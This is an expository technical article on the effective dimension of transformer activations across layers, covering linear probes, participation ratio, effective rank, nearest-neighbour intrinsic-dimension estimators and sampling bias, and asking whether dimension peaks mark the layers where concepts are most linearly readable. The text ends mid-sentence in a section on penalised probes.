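# Effective dimension across the layers of language models, and whether its peaks show where concepts can be read

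## The residual stream, linear probes and the question

Transformer language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, process text through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a long list of numbers, called activations, for every piece of the text. Researchers measure these activations in two ways. The first is geometric and estimates how many directions the activations vary along as the input changes. This estimate is called an effective dimension, and computing it requires no knowledge of what the inputs mean. The second uses inputs that people have labeled, such as sentences marked as positive or negative in tone, and measures how accurately a simple classifier can recover the labels from the activations.

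Both quantities change with depth, and some researchers take the peaks in effective dimension to mark the layers where a simple classifier can best read concepts. Such a guide would be useful, because anyone who wants to detect a concept inside a model, or to steer the model by adding a vector to its activations, must first choose a layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) gathers results on which layers work best. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and then decline. Accuracy for dates and geographical position levels off about halfway up. For a group of six behaviours that includes sycophancy and refusal, the best layer was the 15th of 28.

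Finding those layers required labelled examples and a separate classifier for every layer, and each new concept requires new examples and classifiers. Finding a peak in effective dimension would require only unlabelled text. Theory does not yet predict which layers these are. Lee and colleagues point out that the formal results on linear structure cover only the last layer, while experiments keep finding the clearest structure in the middle layers, for reasons that remain unsettled.

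### From text to a cloud of points

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one, the embedding. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output back, so after layer $l$ a token's vector is

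$$x_l = x_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{l} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are the outputs of the attention step and the MLP in layer $k$. This running total is the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the total until a later layer cancels it, and because of attention the last token's vector can carry information about the whole sentence.

Elhage and colleagues also observe that the residual stream has no privileged axes. Rotating the whole space, and the weight matrices to match, leaves the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate therefore has no guaranteed meaning, and it makes more sense to study directions, as researchers do with both linear probes and effective dimension.

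To study a layer, a researcher runs the model on many texts and keeps one vector from each, either the last token's or the average over all tokens. A thousand texts give a thousand points in a space of perhaps several thousand dimensions, and the shape of this cloud of points differs from layer to layer. Effective dimension summarizes each cloud's shape as one number, and a plot of that number against layer is its depth profile.

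### Training and testing a linear probe

A linear probe uses the same cloud, with a label on each point. It computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $A$ is a matrix with one row per class, $b$ is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The boundaries between classes are therefore flat. The researcher fits $A$ and $b$ on part of the data and measures the probe's accuracy on the rest. This accuracy is the layer's readability for the labeled concept.

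Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, give a typical example. From WordNet, a lexical database, they drew 1,000 word pairs for each of four relations (synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms) and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put each pair into three neutral sentences and trained a probe at every layer of Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B to classify the relation. The training and test pairs had no words in common, so a probe could not succeed by memorizing particular words.

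A linear probe's results depend heavily on how the researcher frames the label. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black against white discs scored 62–75%, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The activations still contained colour, which follows from ownership and whose turn it is, but a linear probe's flat boundary cannot combine those two facts in the way required.

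Information is present in a layer if some function, however complicated, could recover it, and linearly decodable if a linear probe can. Lee and colleagues stress that probing alone cannot show whether the model uses the information. That requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Diera and Scherp inserted and removed internal features tied to a relation in Llama 3.1. This changed the probe's predictions, but they did not measure the effect on the words the model produced. That missing measurement matters for the claim about dimension, because a layer that is ideal for probing could still be a poor place to steer the model.

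### Control tasks and selectivity

High accuracy can come from the probe as well as from the layer. If a representation keeps all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any labelling. To check for this in part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammatical information doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to memorise the tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones.

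They ran the test on ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. A linear probe and an MLP probe tagged parts of speech almost equally well, at 97.2% and 97.3%. On the random tags the linear probe scored 71.2% and the MLP 92.8%, so their selectivities were 26.0 and 4.5 points. Which layer is best can also depend on the score used. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but the second had higher selectivity, 31.4 points to 26.0.

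Selectivity is also an imperfect measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, though other experiments in the same paper pointed the opposite way. The paper traces the conflict to the assumption that a representation holds no information about arbitrary labels. But a random tag attached to a word is still a function of the word, and layers differ in how plainly they preserve word identity. Hewitt and Liang suggest this as the reason for the first layer's small lead in accuracy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property, but that conclusion is too strong given this objection.

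Recent work designs controls to test for specific shortcuts. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, all 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis beat this control, by averages of 0.284 and 0.263 respectively in AUROC, a measure of ranking quality on which chance is 0.5.

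### Other decoders

Some work on dimension and readability uses nonlinear probes. An MLP probe puts a layer of nonlinear units between the activations and the labels, so it can draw curved boundaries and might be able to read the Othello colours. But it has the capacity for memorisation that Hewitt and Liang measured. A change in its accuracy from one layer to the next may also be less informative, since the probe can recover information whether or not the layer holds it in a form that is easy to read.

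A nearest-neighbour classifier fits no weights and gives each point the majority label of the labelled points closest to it. Distances depend on every direction, so a few directions with large variance can outweigh the one that carries the concept, whereas a linear probe can give those directions zero weight. Diera and Scherp found something similar with cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. On bare word pairs in GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, the similarities converged towards nearly the same value for synonyms, antonyms and random pairs, even though linear probes could pick out the antonyms.

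The logit lens decodes a layer into words. A model makes its prediction by multiplying the final vector by an output matrix, which in the largest GPT-2 turns 1,600 numbers into a score for each of 50,257 tokens. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to the middle layers and found that they often give sensible guesses about the next token well before the final layer. But the lens can miss a lot. In a passage that repeats a phrase about plasma, GPT-2 correctly predicts the word "plasma". The lens shows the word only in the very last layers, although the model must have kept some trace of it throughout.

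*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, features may take different forms at different layers, and the output matrix it uses suits the form they take at the last layer. A linear probe trained separately at each layer can fit the form features take there. An early rise under a probe is therefore compatible with a late rise under the logit lens.

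### What "coincide" could mean

Let $D(l)$ be the effective dimension at layer $l$ and $A(l)$ the probe accuracy there. The strictest reading of the claim is that $D$ and $A$ reach their maximum at the same layer. A looser reading is that accuracy first gets close to its maximum at the layer where $D$ peaks. One can also compare the whole curves by computing the correlation between $D$ and $A$ over all layers.

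These readings can give different answers for the same model. Suppose accuracy in a 32-layer network rises steadily until layer 10 and then stays level, while dimension rises to a peak at layer 10 and then falls back to its starting value. The onset of the accuracy plateau matches the peak in dimension exactly. If the curves are made of straight lines, however, their correlation is only about 0.3, because accuracy stays high while dimension falls. Whether the peaks match depends on which layer of the plateau happens to have slightly higher accuracy than the others.

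Real accuracy curves often have this shape. Diera and Scherp report that synonym accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B peaked at 0.74, with a margin of error of 0.03, against an average of 0.72 over all layers. Their largest gap between peak and average was 0.09, for more general terms in the same model. Their confidence intervals for the depth of the peak were wide, and the relations did not peak in a consistent order. They also computed a centre of mass, the average layer number weighted by accuracy, which was near the middle of the stack in every case. This is weak evidence that the middle layers are special, since a flat curve also has its centre of mass at half depth.

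When probe accuracy plateaus across layers, a more informative measure is how much accuracy a researcher loses by probing at the dimension peak instead of the best layer. This loss still needs to be compared with a baseline, because always probing the middle layer loses almost no accuracy on a flat curve.

A concept may also have several peaks. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, criticises the habit of looking for one best layer and treats concept formation as a process spread over a range of layers. He tracks separation, the distance between the average activations of two contrasting classes divided by the spread within them:

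$$S(l) = \frac{\lVert \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B \rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_A + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_B)}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is a class mean and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma$ is the total variance within a class. Across 35 models and seven concepts, Henry's detector found an average of 2.20 zones per concept per model, where a zone is the stretch of layers around one peak. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, temporal order peaked at layers 4 and 12. When a concept had a shallow and a deep peak, the directions separating the classes at the two peaks were far from identical, with average cosines between 0.12 and 0.41.

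The preprint needs to be read with caution. Henry, its sole author, posted it in May 2026 and withdrew several claims in a revision that August, and none of its seven predictions is currently confirmed. The zones cover every layer by construction, so a concept's zones would extend over depth whatever the data showed. The number of peaks is informative, but the revision cut it from 3.4 to 2.20. Separation can also fall without the concept becoming harder to read, because a few directions with a large spread can inflate the denominator of $S(l)$ while a linear probe reads the concept as well as before.

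In his GPT-2-XL example, the strongest peaks for the seven concepts ranged from 27% of the way through the network (negation) to 94% (credibility). If the layers where probes are most accurate vary as widely, a single dimension profile computed on general text cannot identify the best layer for every concept, though profiles computed separately on each concept's own examples might.

Correlation over layers has a different weakness: any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to correlate, whatever their causes. For example, the layer number and its square correlate at about 0.97 over a few dozen layers. Neighbouring layers also share most of their content because each only adds to a running total, so 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations.

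Henry reports a case where controlling for depth changed the conclusion. Probing just past the end of a zone gave a more precise direction than probing at the separation peak in 341 of 493 trials (69%), which is what we would expect if directions settle there. But it beat probing at layers matched for depth in only 263 of 493 trials (about 53%), so most of the advantage came from going deeper, and the particular layer added little. A study of dimension can avoid the same mistake by removing the trend with depth before correlating the curves, or by correlating the changes between adjacent layers. A better test is to compare models whose dimension peaks lie at different depths and check whether the accuracy curves shift with the peaks.

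## How effective dimension is measured

Dimension peaks can be compared between models only if $D(l)$ is the same quantity for each model. Researchers compute it in several ways, and the resulting values can differ by a factor of twenty on the same data.

Most measures of effective dimension start from a layer's covariance matrix. For a residual stream of width $d$, this is a $d \times d$ table of how each pair of coordinates varies together across the texts. Its eigenvectors are the principal directions of the cloud of points, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$, which form the layer's spectrum, are the variances along those directions. If the variance were split equally among ten directions, the spectrum would have ten equal eigenvalues followed by zeros, and the effective dimension would be ten. Real spectra fall off gradually. Del Giudice (2020), in a tutorial with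 examples from personality psychology, describes effective dimension as the equivalent number of directions with equal variance, which can take any value from 1 to the number of variables. The measures differ in how much a direction with little variance adds to that number.

### The participation ratio

The participation ratio (PR) is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

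$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If one direction carries all the variance, the numerator and denominator are equal and PR is 1. If $k$ directions each carry variance $\lambda$ and the rest carry none, PR is $(k\lambda)^2/(k\lambda^2) = k$, so a cloud with equal variance in all $d$ directions has a PR of $d$. PR always lies between 1 and $d$ because variances are non-negative, so the square of their sum is at least the sum of their squares and, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, at most $d$ times the sum of their squares.

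The formula comes from the physics of vibrating solids. In a perfect crystal a vibration spreads through the whole material, but in a glass it may involve only a few atoms. Bell and Dean (1970), in *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica*, computed the vibrations of model silica glasses and found that they were generally less spread out than those of crystals. The vibrations were most localised at high frequencies and near the edges of frequency bands. Mechanistic Validity's *Participation Ratio*, a reference page for people who analyse circuits inside models, credits the paper with the original measure.

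*Structural, mechanical, and vibrational properties of particulate physical gels* (2021) gives the physicists' version. If $e_i$ is the displacement of particle $i$ in a vibration of $N$ particles, scaled so that the squared displacements add up to 1, then

$$P = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_i (e_i \cdot e_i)^2\right]^{-1}$$

$P$ is 1 when all the particles move equally and $1/N$ when only one moves, so $NP$ is the effective number of particles taking part. In *Dynamics of SiO2 glasses*, the most localised vibrations have a participation ratio of 0.012, which corresponds to about 8 atoms. Replacing the squared displacement of particle $i$ with the variance along direction $i$ turns $NP$ into the PR of a spectrum. Physicists usually report the fraction, while interpretability researchers usually report the count, though some divide it by $d$. A reader therefore needs to know which of the two a plot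 shows.

Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, applied PR to existing recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys reaching in eight directions. PR was 7.1 for the 109 neurons recorded in one monkey and 4.6 for the 42 in the other. The researchers preferred PR to counting principal components because it is easier to handle in proofs. Its numerator is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal entries and its denominator is the sum of the squares of all the entries, so computing PR doesn't require solving for the eigenvalues.

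In *Intention Collapse*, Vera (2026) applies the same formula to language models. He runs 200 benchmark questions through Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, keeps the vector at the last token of each prompt, subtracts the mean and computes PR for each layer.

### Effective rank, stable rank and variance thresholds

Effective rank starts from each direction's share of the total variance, $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$. The shares add up to 1, so one can treat them as probabilities and take their entropy. The exponential of the entropy is the effective rank:

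$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Like PR, the effective rank equals $k$ when $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Roy and Vetterli introduced it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for signal processing, where many problems require a low-rank matrix. Ordinary rank is impractical to minimise because it takes only whole-number values, so they wanted a version that varies continuously.

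Their definition uses singular values. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study of training a web agent by reinforcement learning, cites this definition but uses covariance eigenvalues instead. The singular values of a centred data matrix are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots narrows the relative gap between large and small values, so the singular-value version gives a higher number whenever the nonzero eigenvalues are unequal.

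Stable rank is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue. Gan and colleagues write it as $\lVert X \rVert_F^2 / \lVert X \rVert_2^2$, where $X$ is the matrix of hidden states. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $X$, and the denominator is the square of its largest singular value.

The oldest method is to count the components needed to reach a chosen share $r$ of the variance, often 90%. The count is the smallest $D$ for which the top $D$ eigenvalues add up to at least that share. It is easy to explain, but it depends on $r$, and the data don't determine what $r$ should be.

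PR, effective rank and stable rank all belong to one family,

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^q\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

with $q = 2$ for PR, the limit $q \to 1$ for effective rank and the limit $q \to \infty$ for stable rank. Raising a small share to a high power makes it negligible, so the higher $q$ is, the less the small eigenvalues count. When all three use eigenvalues, stable rank is never above PR and PR is never above effective rank.

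### One spectrum, several answers

If a spectrum has one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine of 1, the eigenvalues add up to 199 and their squares to 10,099, so PR is $199^2/10{,}099$, or about 3.9. Effective rank is about 19.7. Reaching 90% of the variance takes 81 components, because the first contributes 100 of the 179.1 units required and each of the others contributes 1.

The table below compares this spectrum with two others that have the same largest eigenvalue and total variance. The remaining 99 units of variance lie along 9 directions in one spectrum and 990 in another.

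| Measure | 100, then ninety-nine of 1 | 100, then nine of 11 | 100, then 990 of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Participation ratio | 3.9 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 19.7 | 6.0 | 61.8 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 88.2 | 9.1 | 918 |
| Components for 90% of variance | 81 | 9 | 792 |

PR hardly changes while the number of directions grows a hundredfold because $1/\mathrm{PR} = \sum_i p_i^2$ is an average of the shares, weighted by the shares themselves. In the first spectrum, the top direction holds half the variance but contributes 99% of this sum and only about 12% of the entropy used to compute the effective rank. A layer could therefore gain or lose hundreds of low-variance directions with almost no change in its PR.

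Gao and colleagues give a rule of thumb: if the PR is $N$, the top $N$ components usually hold 80% to 90% of the variance. This works for the smooth spectra they had in mind. For eigenvalues that decay as $e^{-i/D}$, the PR is $2D$ and the top $2D$ components hold about 86%. But in the first spectrum of the table, the top four components hold only 52%. The rule fails when one direction has much more variance than any other and the rest form a long flat tail. In language models, massive activations (values far larger than the rest, usually in a few coordinates of particular tokens) can produce such a spectrum.

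Multiplying every eigenvalue by the same constant doesn't change any of these measures, so they don't depend on the overall size of the cloud, and a tight cloud can have a high dimension. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors on each of twelve topics from 15 language models and converted them to vectors with a separate embedding model. Within each model's answers, metaphors about time had the smallest total variance of any topic. Yet time ranked first or second on effective rank and PR. Most of the answers compared time to a river, and the small remaining differences were spread over many directions.

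A single number also cannot show the shape of a spectrum. A PR of 3.9 could come from about four equal directions or from one dominant direction and ninety-nine weak ones. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they used the exponential of the entropy to count the images models compared time to. Among responses that committed to one metaphor, the effective number was 1.86, close to the value for two equally common images, even though the river alone accounted for 85%.

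### Nearest-neighbour estimates of intrinsic dimension

Another family of estimators counts the data points inside a ball around a point and measures how fast that count grows with the radius, without using the covariance matrix. If the data lie along a line, doubling the radius doubles the count. On a surface it multiplies the count by four, and in $D$ dimensions by $2^D$. The $D$ that fits the measured growth is the intrinsic dimension (ID), the number of independent ways a point can move and stay within the data.

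TwoNN, short for two nearest neighbours, estimates ID from two distances per point. For each point one finds the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and $r_2$ to its second nearest, and takes the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The method assumes that the density of points is roughly constant within the radius $r_2$. Then, given the position of the second neighbour, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/m$ of the centre is the ratio of the two volumes, so

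$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-D}$$

The density itself has dropped out, which is why TwoNN can cope with data that are crowded in one region and sparse in another. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat{D} = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}$$

One can also plot $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln \mu$, where $F$ is the fraction of points with a smaller ratio, and fit a straight line through the origin, whose slope is $D$. The plot also shows whether the points follow a line. Analysts often leave out the largest ratios because the assumption of constant density is least likely to hold there.

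High dimensions are hard to measure this way. The median ratio is $2^{1/D}$, which is 2 on a line, about 1.07 in ten dimensions and about 1.007 in a hundred. The median ratios for 80 and 100 dimensions differ only in the third decimal place. More data help slowly, because halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes $2^D$ times as many points, or about a million times in 20 dimensions. In practice the neighbours stay far away, the density varies between them, and the estimate tends to be too low.

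GRIDE, the generalised ratios intrinsic dimension estimator, extends TwoNN by replacing the first and second neighbours with the $n_1$-th and $n_2$-th, usually with $n_2 = 2n_1$. Given the position of the $n_2$-th neighbour, the closer points are distributed uniformly in the ball of radius $r_{n_2}$, so $(r_{n_1}/r_{n_2})^D$ follows a beta distribution with parameters $n_1$ and $n_2 - n_1$. The estimate is the $D$ that makes the observed ratios most likely.

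Repeating the calculation for $n_1 = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on gives ID as a function of distance. At the shortest distances, small random variation in every direction can push the estimate up. At long distances, the data may curve or the density may change, which also shifts the estimate. Researchers usually look for a plateau between the two and read the ID there. If there is no plateau, the data have no single ID, and the researcher has to report the distance along with the estimate. For a depth profile, the researcher also has to choose the distance by the same rule at every layer. Otherwise a peak may only reflect a change in where the curve was read.

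### A curve with one intrinsic dimension and a participation ratio of 100

The two families can disagree completely. Consider a closed curve in 100 dimensions,

$$x(t) = (\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$$

with $t$ running from 0 to $2\pi$. One number, $t$, fixes the position of a point, so the ID is 1. Over the full circuit each coordinate has a variance of ½ and no two coordinates correlate. The covariance matrix has 100 equal eigenvalues, and PR is 100.

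With 1,000 random points on this curve, each point's nearest neighbours are the ones beside it along the curve, and TwoNN estimates a dimension of about 1. With 30 points, the curve usually changes direction between one point and the next. A point's nearest neighbours are then almost as far away as all the other points, so TwoNN cannot recover the curve's dimension.

Gao and colleagues derived how PR grows for curves of this kind. Suppose a path lasts for a time $T$, and activity at two moments stays similar only if they are less than about $\tau$ apart. If the similarity falls off as a Gaussian and $T$ is much longer than $\tau$, then

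$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau}$$

A path lasting 50 correlation times has a PR of about 40, and one twice as long has a PR of about 80, but both have an ID of 1. In their averaged monkey recordings, only time and reach angle varied, so the activity lay on a surface with an ID of 2, but its PR was 7.1 in one animal and 4.6 in the other.

ID can also be larger than PR. A Gaussian cloud with the first spectrum in the table above has an ID of 100, because it has some extent in all 100 directions, but its PR is 3.9. Neither measure limits the other, so if one study finds a peak in ID at a quarter of a model's depth and another finds a peak in PR at two thirds, the results are compatible even for the same model and texts.

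### Centring, rescaling and layer normalisation

Covariance is computed after subtracting the mean, but this step is easy to skip when taking the singular values of activations. If it is skipped, the mean counts as a direction. For example, a cloud of points with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions has a PR of 100 when centred. If the cloud's mean is 30 from the origin and is not subtracted, the largest eigenvalue becomes 901 and PR falls to about 1.2. Vera centres the data at each layer. Nearest-neighbour estimates need no centring, because moving the whole cloud doesn't change the distances between points.

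Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance changes PR by an amount that depends on the axes. If the eigenvalue of 100 in the worked spectrum belongs to a single coordinate, rescaling raises PR from 3.9 to 100. If the same large direction is instead spread evenly over all 100 coordinates, each has a variance of 1.99, so rescaling divides them all by the same amount and PR stays at 3.9. Before rescaling, the two clouds differ only by a rotation. Since the residual stream has no privileged axes, PR after rescaling depends partly on an arbitrary choice of axes.

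Rescaling also complicates comparisons with probes. Vera rescales every coordinate before training his probes but only centres the data before computing PR. Each choice makes sense for its own purpose, since probes with a penalty on large weights work better on rescaled inputs, but the PR then describes a differently shaped cloud of points from the one the probe was trained on.

Layer normalisation raises a similar problem for whole vectors. In most current models, each attention step and MLP works on a normalised copy of the residual stream. The normalisation divides each token's vector by a measure of its size, which gives all the vectors about the same length, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. In the raw stream, lengths can vary a great deal, and long vectors dominate the covariance. For example, 1,000 points from a cloud with equal variance in 100 directions have a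 PR of about 91. Making one point thirty times longer lowers the PR to about 4, and scaling every vector to the same length brings it back to about 91.

Effective dimension can be measured on either the raw stream, which layers add to, or the normalised copy, which they compute with. A profile has to use the same one throughout, but several common implementations return the raw stream for every layer except the last, where they return it after the model's final normalisation. This alone may cause a jump in PR at the last layer of a published profile. ID is less sensitive to normalisation because setting all lengths equal removes at most one degree of freedom, though it can change which points are neighbours.

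### Which tokens and which texts

Some researchers keep every token's vector instead of only the last one or the mean, and this choice changes the measured dimension. When only the last token's vector is kept, the result also depends on how the texts end. If every prompt ends with the same formatting token, the vectors differ only because of context. Different final words add further variation, most of all in the early layers, where the vector is still close to the embedding.

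The covariance over all tokens is the sum of the covariance between texts and the covariance within them. Averaging over the tokens in each text mostly removes the second part, so PR can change even when the model and layer stay the same. Suppose texts differ from one another with a variance of 1 in each of ten directions, while tokens within a text vary independently with a variance of 1 in each of a hundred other directions. PR over all tokens is 110. Averaging 100 tokens per text shrinks the variance in those hundred directions to 0.01 each, and PR falls to about 12.

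Including the first token can cause problems for both TwoNN and PR. In a left-to-right model, the first token has no earlier context, so its vector is identical in every text if all texts begin with the same start marker. TwoNN then divides zero by zero at those points. Massive activations also often occur at the first token, and they lower PR.

The choice of texts limits how high any of these measures can be. Gao and colleagues proved that PR cannot exceed the number of neurons recorded, nor a quantity they call neural task complexity, which is larger when the task covers a wider range of conditions and when activity changes quickly from one condition to the next. Neural task complexity was 10.5 and 8.6 for the two monkeys. PR fell in proportion when the researchers cut the recordings to shorter stretches of the reach, but hardly changed when they discarded half or two thirds of the neurons.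 For a finite set of stimuli, such as a list of sentences, the limit is the number of stimuli. A probing dataset of a thousand sentences built from a few templates can still have a low PR at every layer, because the sentences vary so little.

However, more varied texts don't always raise PR. If English texts form a cloud with a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions, their PR is 100. Adding an equal number of French texts that form an identical cloud 20 units away increases the variance along the direction between the clouds by 100, and PR falls to about 3.9. The same gap that lowers PR would let a linear probe tell the two languages apart at that layer almost without error.

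### Sample size

Neuroscientists can record only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a brain area, but every coordinate of a language model's activations is available, so the limit is the number of texts. A covariance matrix estimated from $N$ points has at most $N-1$ nonzero eigenvalues, so with 200 questions per condition, Vera's PR could not exceed 199. PR is usually well below this limit, and a short calculation gives the difference.

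Gao and colleagues use the fact that the $d \times d$ covariance matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to a constant, as the $N \times N$ matrix $G$ of dot products between the centred points. PR is therefore also

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i G_{ii}\right)^2}{\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^2}$$

For points drawn from a Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every direction, each $G_{ii}$ is about $d$, and the square of each off-diagonal entry averages about $d$. The numerator is then $N^2d^2$. The denominator is roughly $Nd^2$ from the diagonal plus $N^2d$ from the rest, which gives

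$$\mathrm{PR} \approx \frac{d}{1 + d/N}$$

A layer of width 4,096 that used every direction equally would have a measured PR of about 804 with 1,000 texts and about 2,906 with 10,000. Nearly the same formula holds for Gaussian data with an uneven spectrum, with the true PR in place of $d$.

The bias lowers peaks much more than valleys. With 200 texts, a layer with a true PR of 20 comes out at about 18 and one with a true PR of 2,000 at about 182, so a hundredfold difference shrinks to tenfold. A layer with a true PR of 1,000 comes out at about 167. The layers keep their order on average, but the gap between 167 and 182 is small enough for sampling noise to move the peak to a different layer.

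Vera repeated his measurements with subsets of 25 to 200 questions and reports that the patterns he emphasises held at every size. This is a good check on whether one condition scores higher than another, but it can't show that the values have converged, because biased estimates can keep the same ordering at every sample size.

The derivation also suggests a correction. The bias comes from the diagonal of $G$, where each point meets itself, so one can leave those entries out of the denominator and average over the remaining pairs:

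$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i G_{ii}\right)^2}{\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} G_{ij}^2}$$

For the isotropic Gaussian, this gives $d^2/d = d$, apart from a small error from estimating the mean. When only a published PR is available, we can use the approximation $1/\mathrm{PR}_{\text{true}} \approx 1/\mathrm{PR}_{\text{measured}} - 1/N$, which corrects 804 to roughly 4,100.

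In that example, the correction turns a 1% error in the measured PR into an error of about 5%, and it amplifies errors more as the measured value approaches $N$. The correction also assumes independent points. A hundred thousand tokens from 500 articles are not a hundred thousand independent samples, so using the token count in the formula makes the bias look negligible when it may not be. Effective rank and component counts have no comparably simple correction, because they depend on the small eigenvalues, which a limited sample distorts badly.

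### What a paper has to report

For its depth profile to be comparable with another's, a paper needs to give:

- the exact formula, including whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values, whether it divides by the width, and the share of variance behind any component count
- the number of independent texts as well as the number of points, with the result at half that number or a corrected estimate
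- the source of the texts, their length and any shared template or ending
- which tokens went in, how the authors pooled them, and what they did with the first token
- where in each layer they took the activations, and whether the last layer's come before or after the final normalisation
- any centring or rescaling, and whether the probes used the same data
- for ID, the estimator, the neighbours it used and how the estimate changes with scale
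- the value at each layer, since an average such as Vera's summary index, which weights layers by their total variance, hides where the peak is
- ideally the spectra themselves, from which a reader can work out every variance-based measure in this section

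## What theory says about dimension and linear readability

A layer's PR does not determine how well a linear probe can read a concept there. PR depends on each direction's share of the variance, and a probe can compensate for any set of shares by weighting some directions more than others.

### Stretching the cloud changes PR but not the best accuracy

Multiplying every activation $h$ at a layer by an invertible matrix $M$ does not change the best accuracy that a linear probe can reach, but it can change PR. If a probe computed $Ah + b$ on the old activations, replacing $A$ with $AM^{-1}$ gives every text the same scores on the new ones, because $AM^{-1}Mh = Ah$. The covariance matrix changes from $\Sigma$ to $M\Sigma M^\top$. If the activations vary in all $d$ directions, a suitable $M$ can turn $\Sigma$ into any other full-rank covariance matrix, so PR can take any value from just above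 1 up to $d$.

In a simple example, two equally common classes each form a Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction and means at +1 and −1 along the first direction. The best boundary runs midway between the means. A point is misclassified only if it lies more than one standard deviation from its class mean towards the other class, so the accuracy is 84.1%. The gap between the means raises the overall variance in the first direction to 2, which makes PR $101^2/103$, or about 99.

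Stretching one of the other directions a hundredfold raises its variance to 10,000 and lowers PR to about 1.02. The best accuracy is still 84.1%, because the best probe gives that direction zero weight. Stretching the concept's own direction by the same factor instead lowers PR to about 1.01 and also leaves the best accuracy at 84.1%.

Better separation can also lower PR, as it did for the clouds of English and French texts. Moving the class means to +3 and −3 in the original cloud raises accuracy to 99.9% and cuts PR to about 60.

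By contrast, an invertible linear map doesn't change a point cloud's true ID, though it can change an estimate from a finite sample by changing which points are neighbours. But ID doesn't determine readability either, since it is 100 in every version of this example, including the one with 99.9% accuracy.

Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, acknowledge that variance-based measures are problematic because normalisation can rescale the variance of any dimension arbitrarily. They therefore compare effective dimension only between networks with similar architectures. The invariance argument rules out a general law that ties accuracy to PR. Trained language models may still show a consistent relation between the two, since their layers are not arbitrary stretchings of one another, but only measurements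 can establish this.

### Few labels and penalties on large weights

The invariance holds for the best probe that could be trained with unlimited labels. It also holds for some probes trained on limited data. Logistic regression, for example, makes the same predictions before and after an invertible map if there are more examples than directions, the classes overlap and there is no penalty on large weights.

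Most probes do carry a penalty, usually on the sum of the squared weights. If a concept's direction shrinks a hundredfold, the probe needs a weight 100 times larger to produce the same scores, and the penalty on that weight grows 10,000 times. Ridge regression, a linear regression with this penalty, shows the effect exactly. Along a principal direction with variance $\lambda_i$, it multiplies the unpenalised weight by

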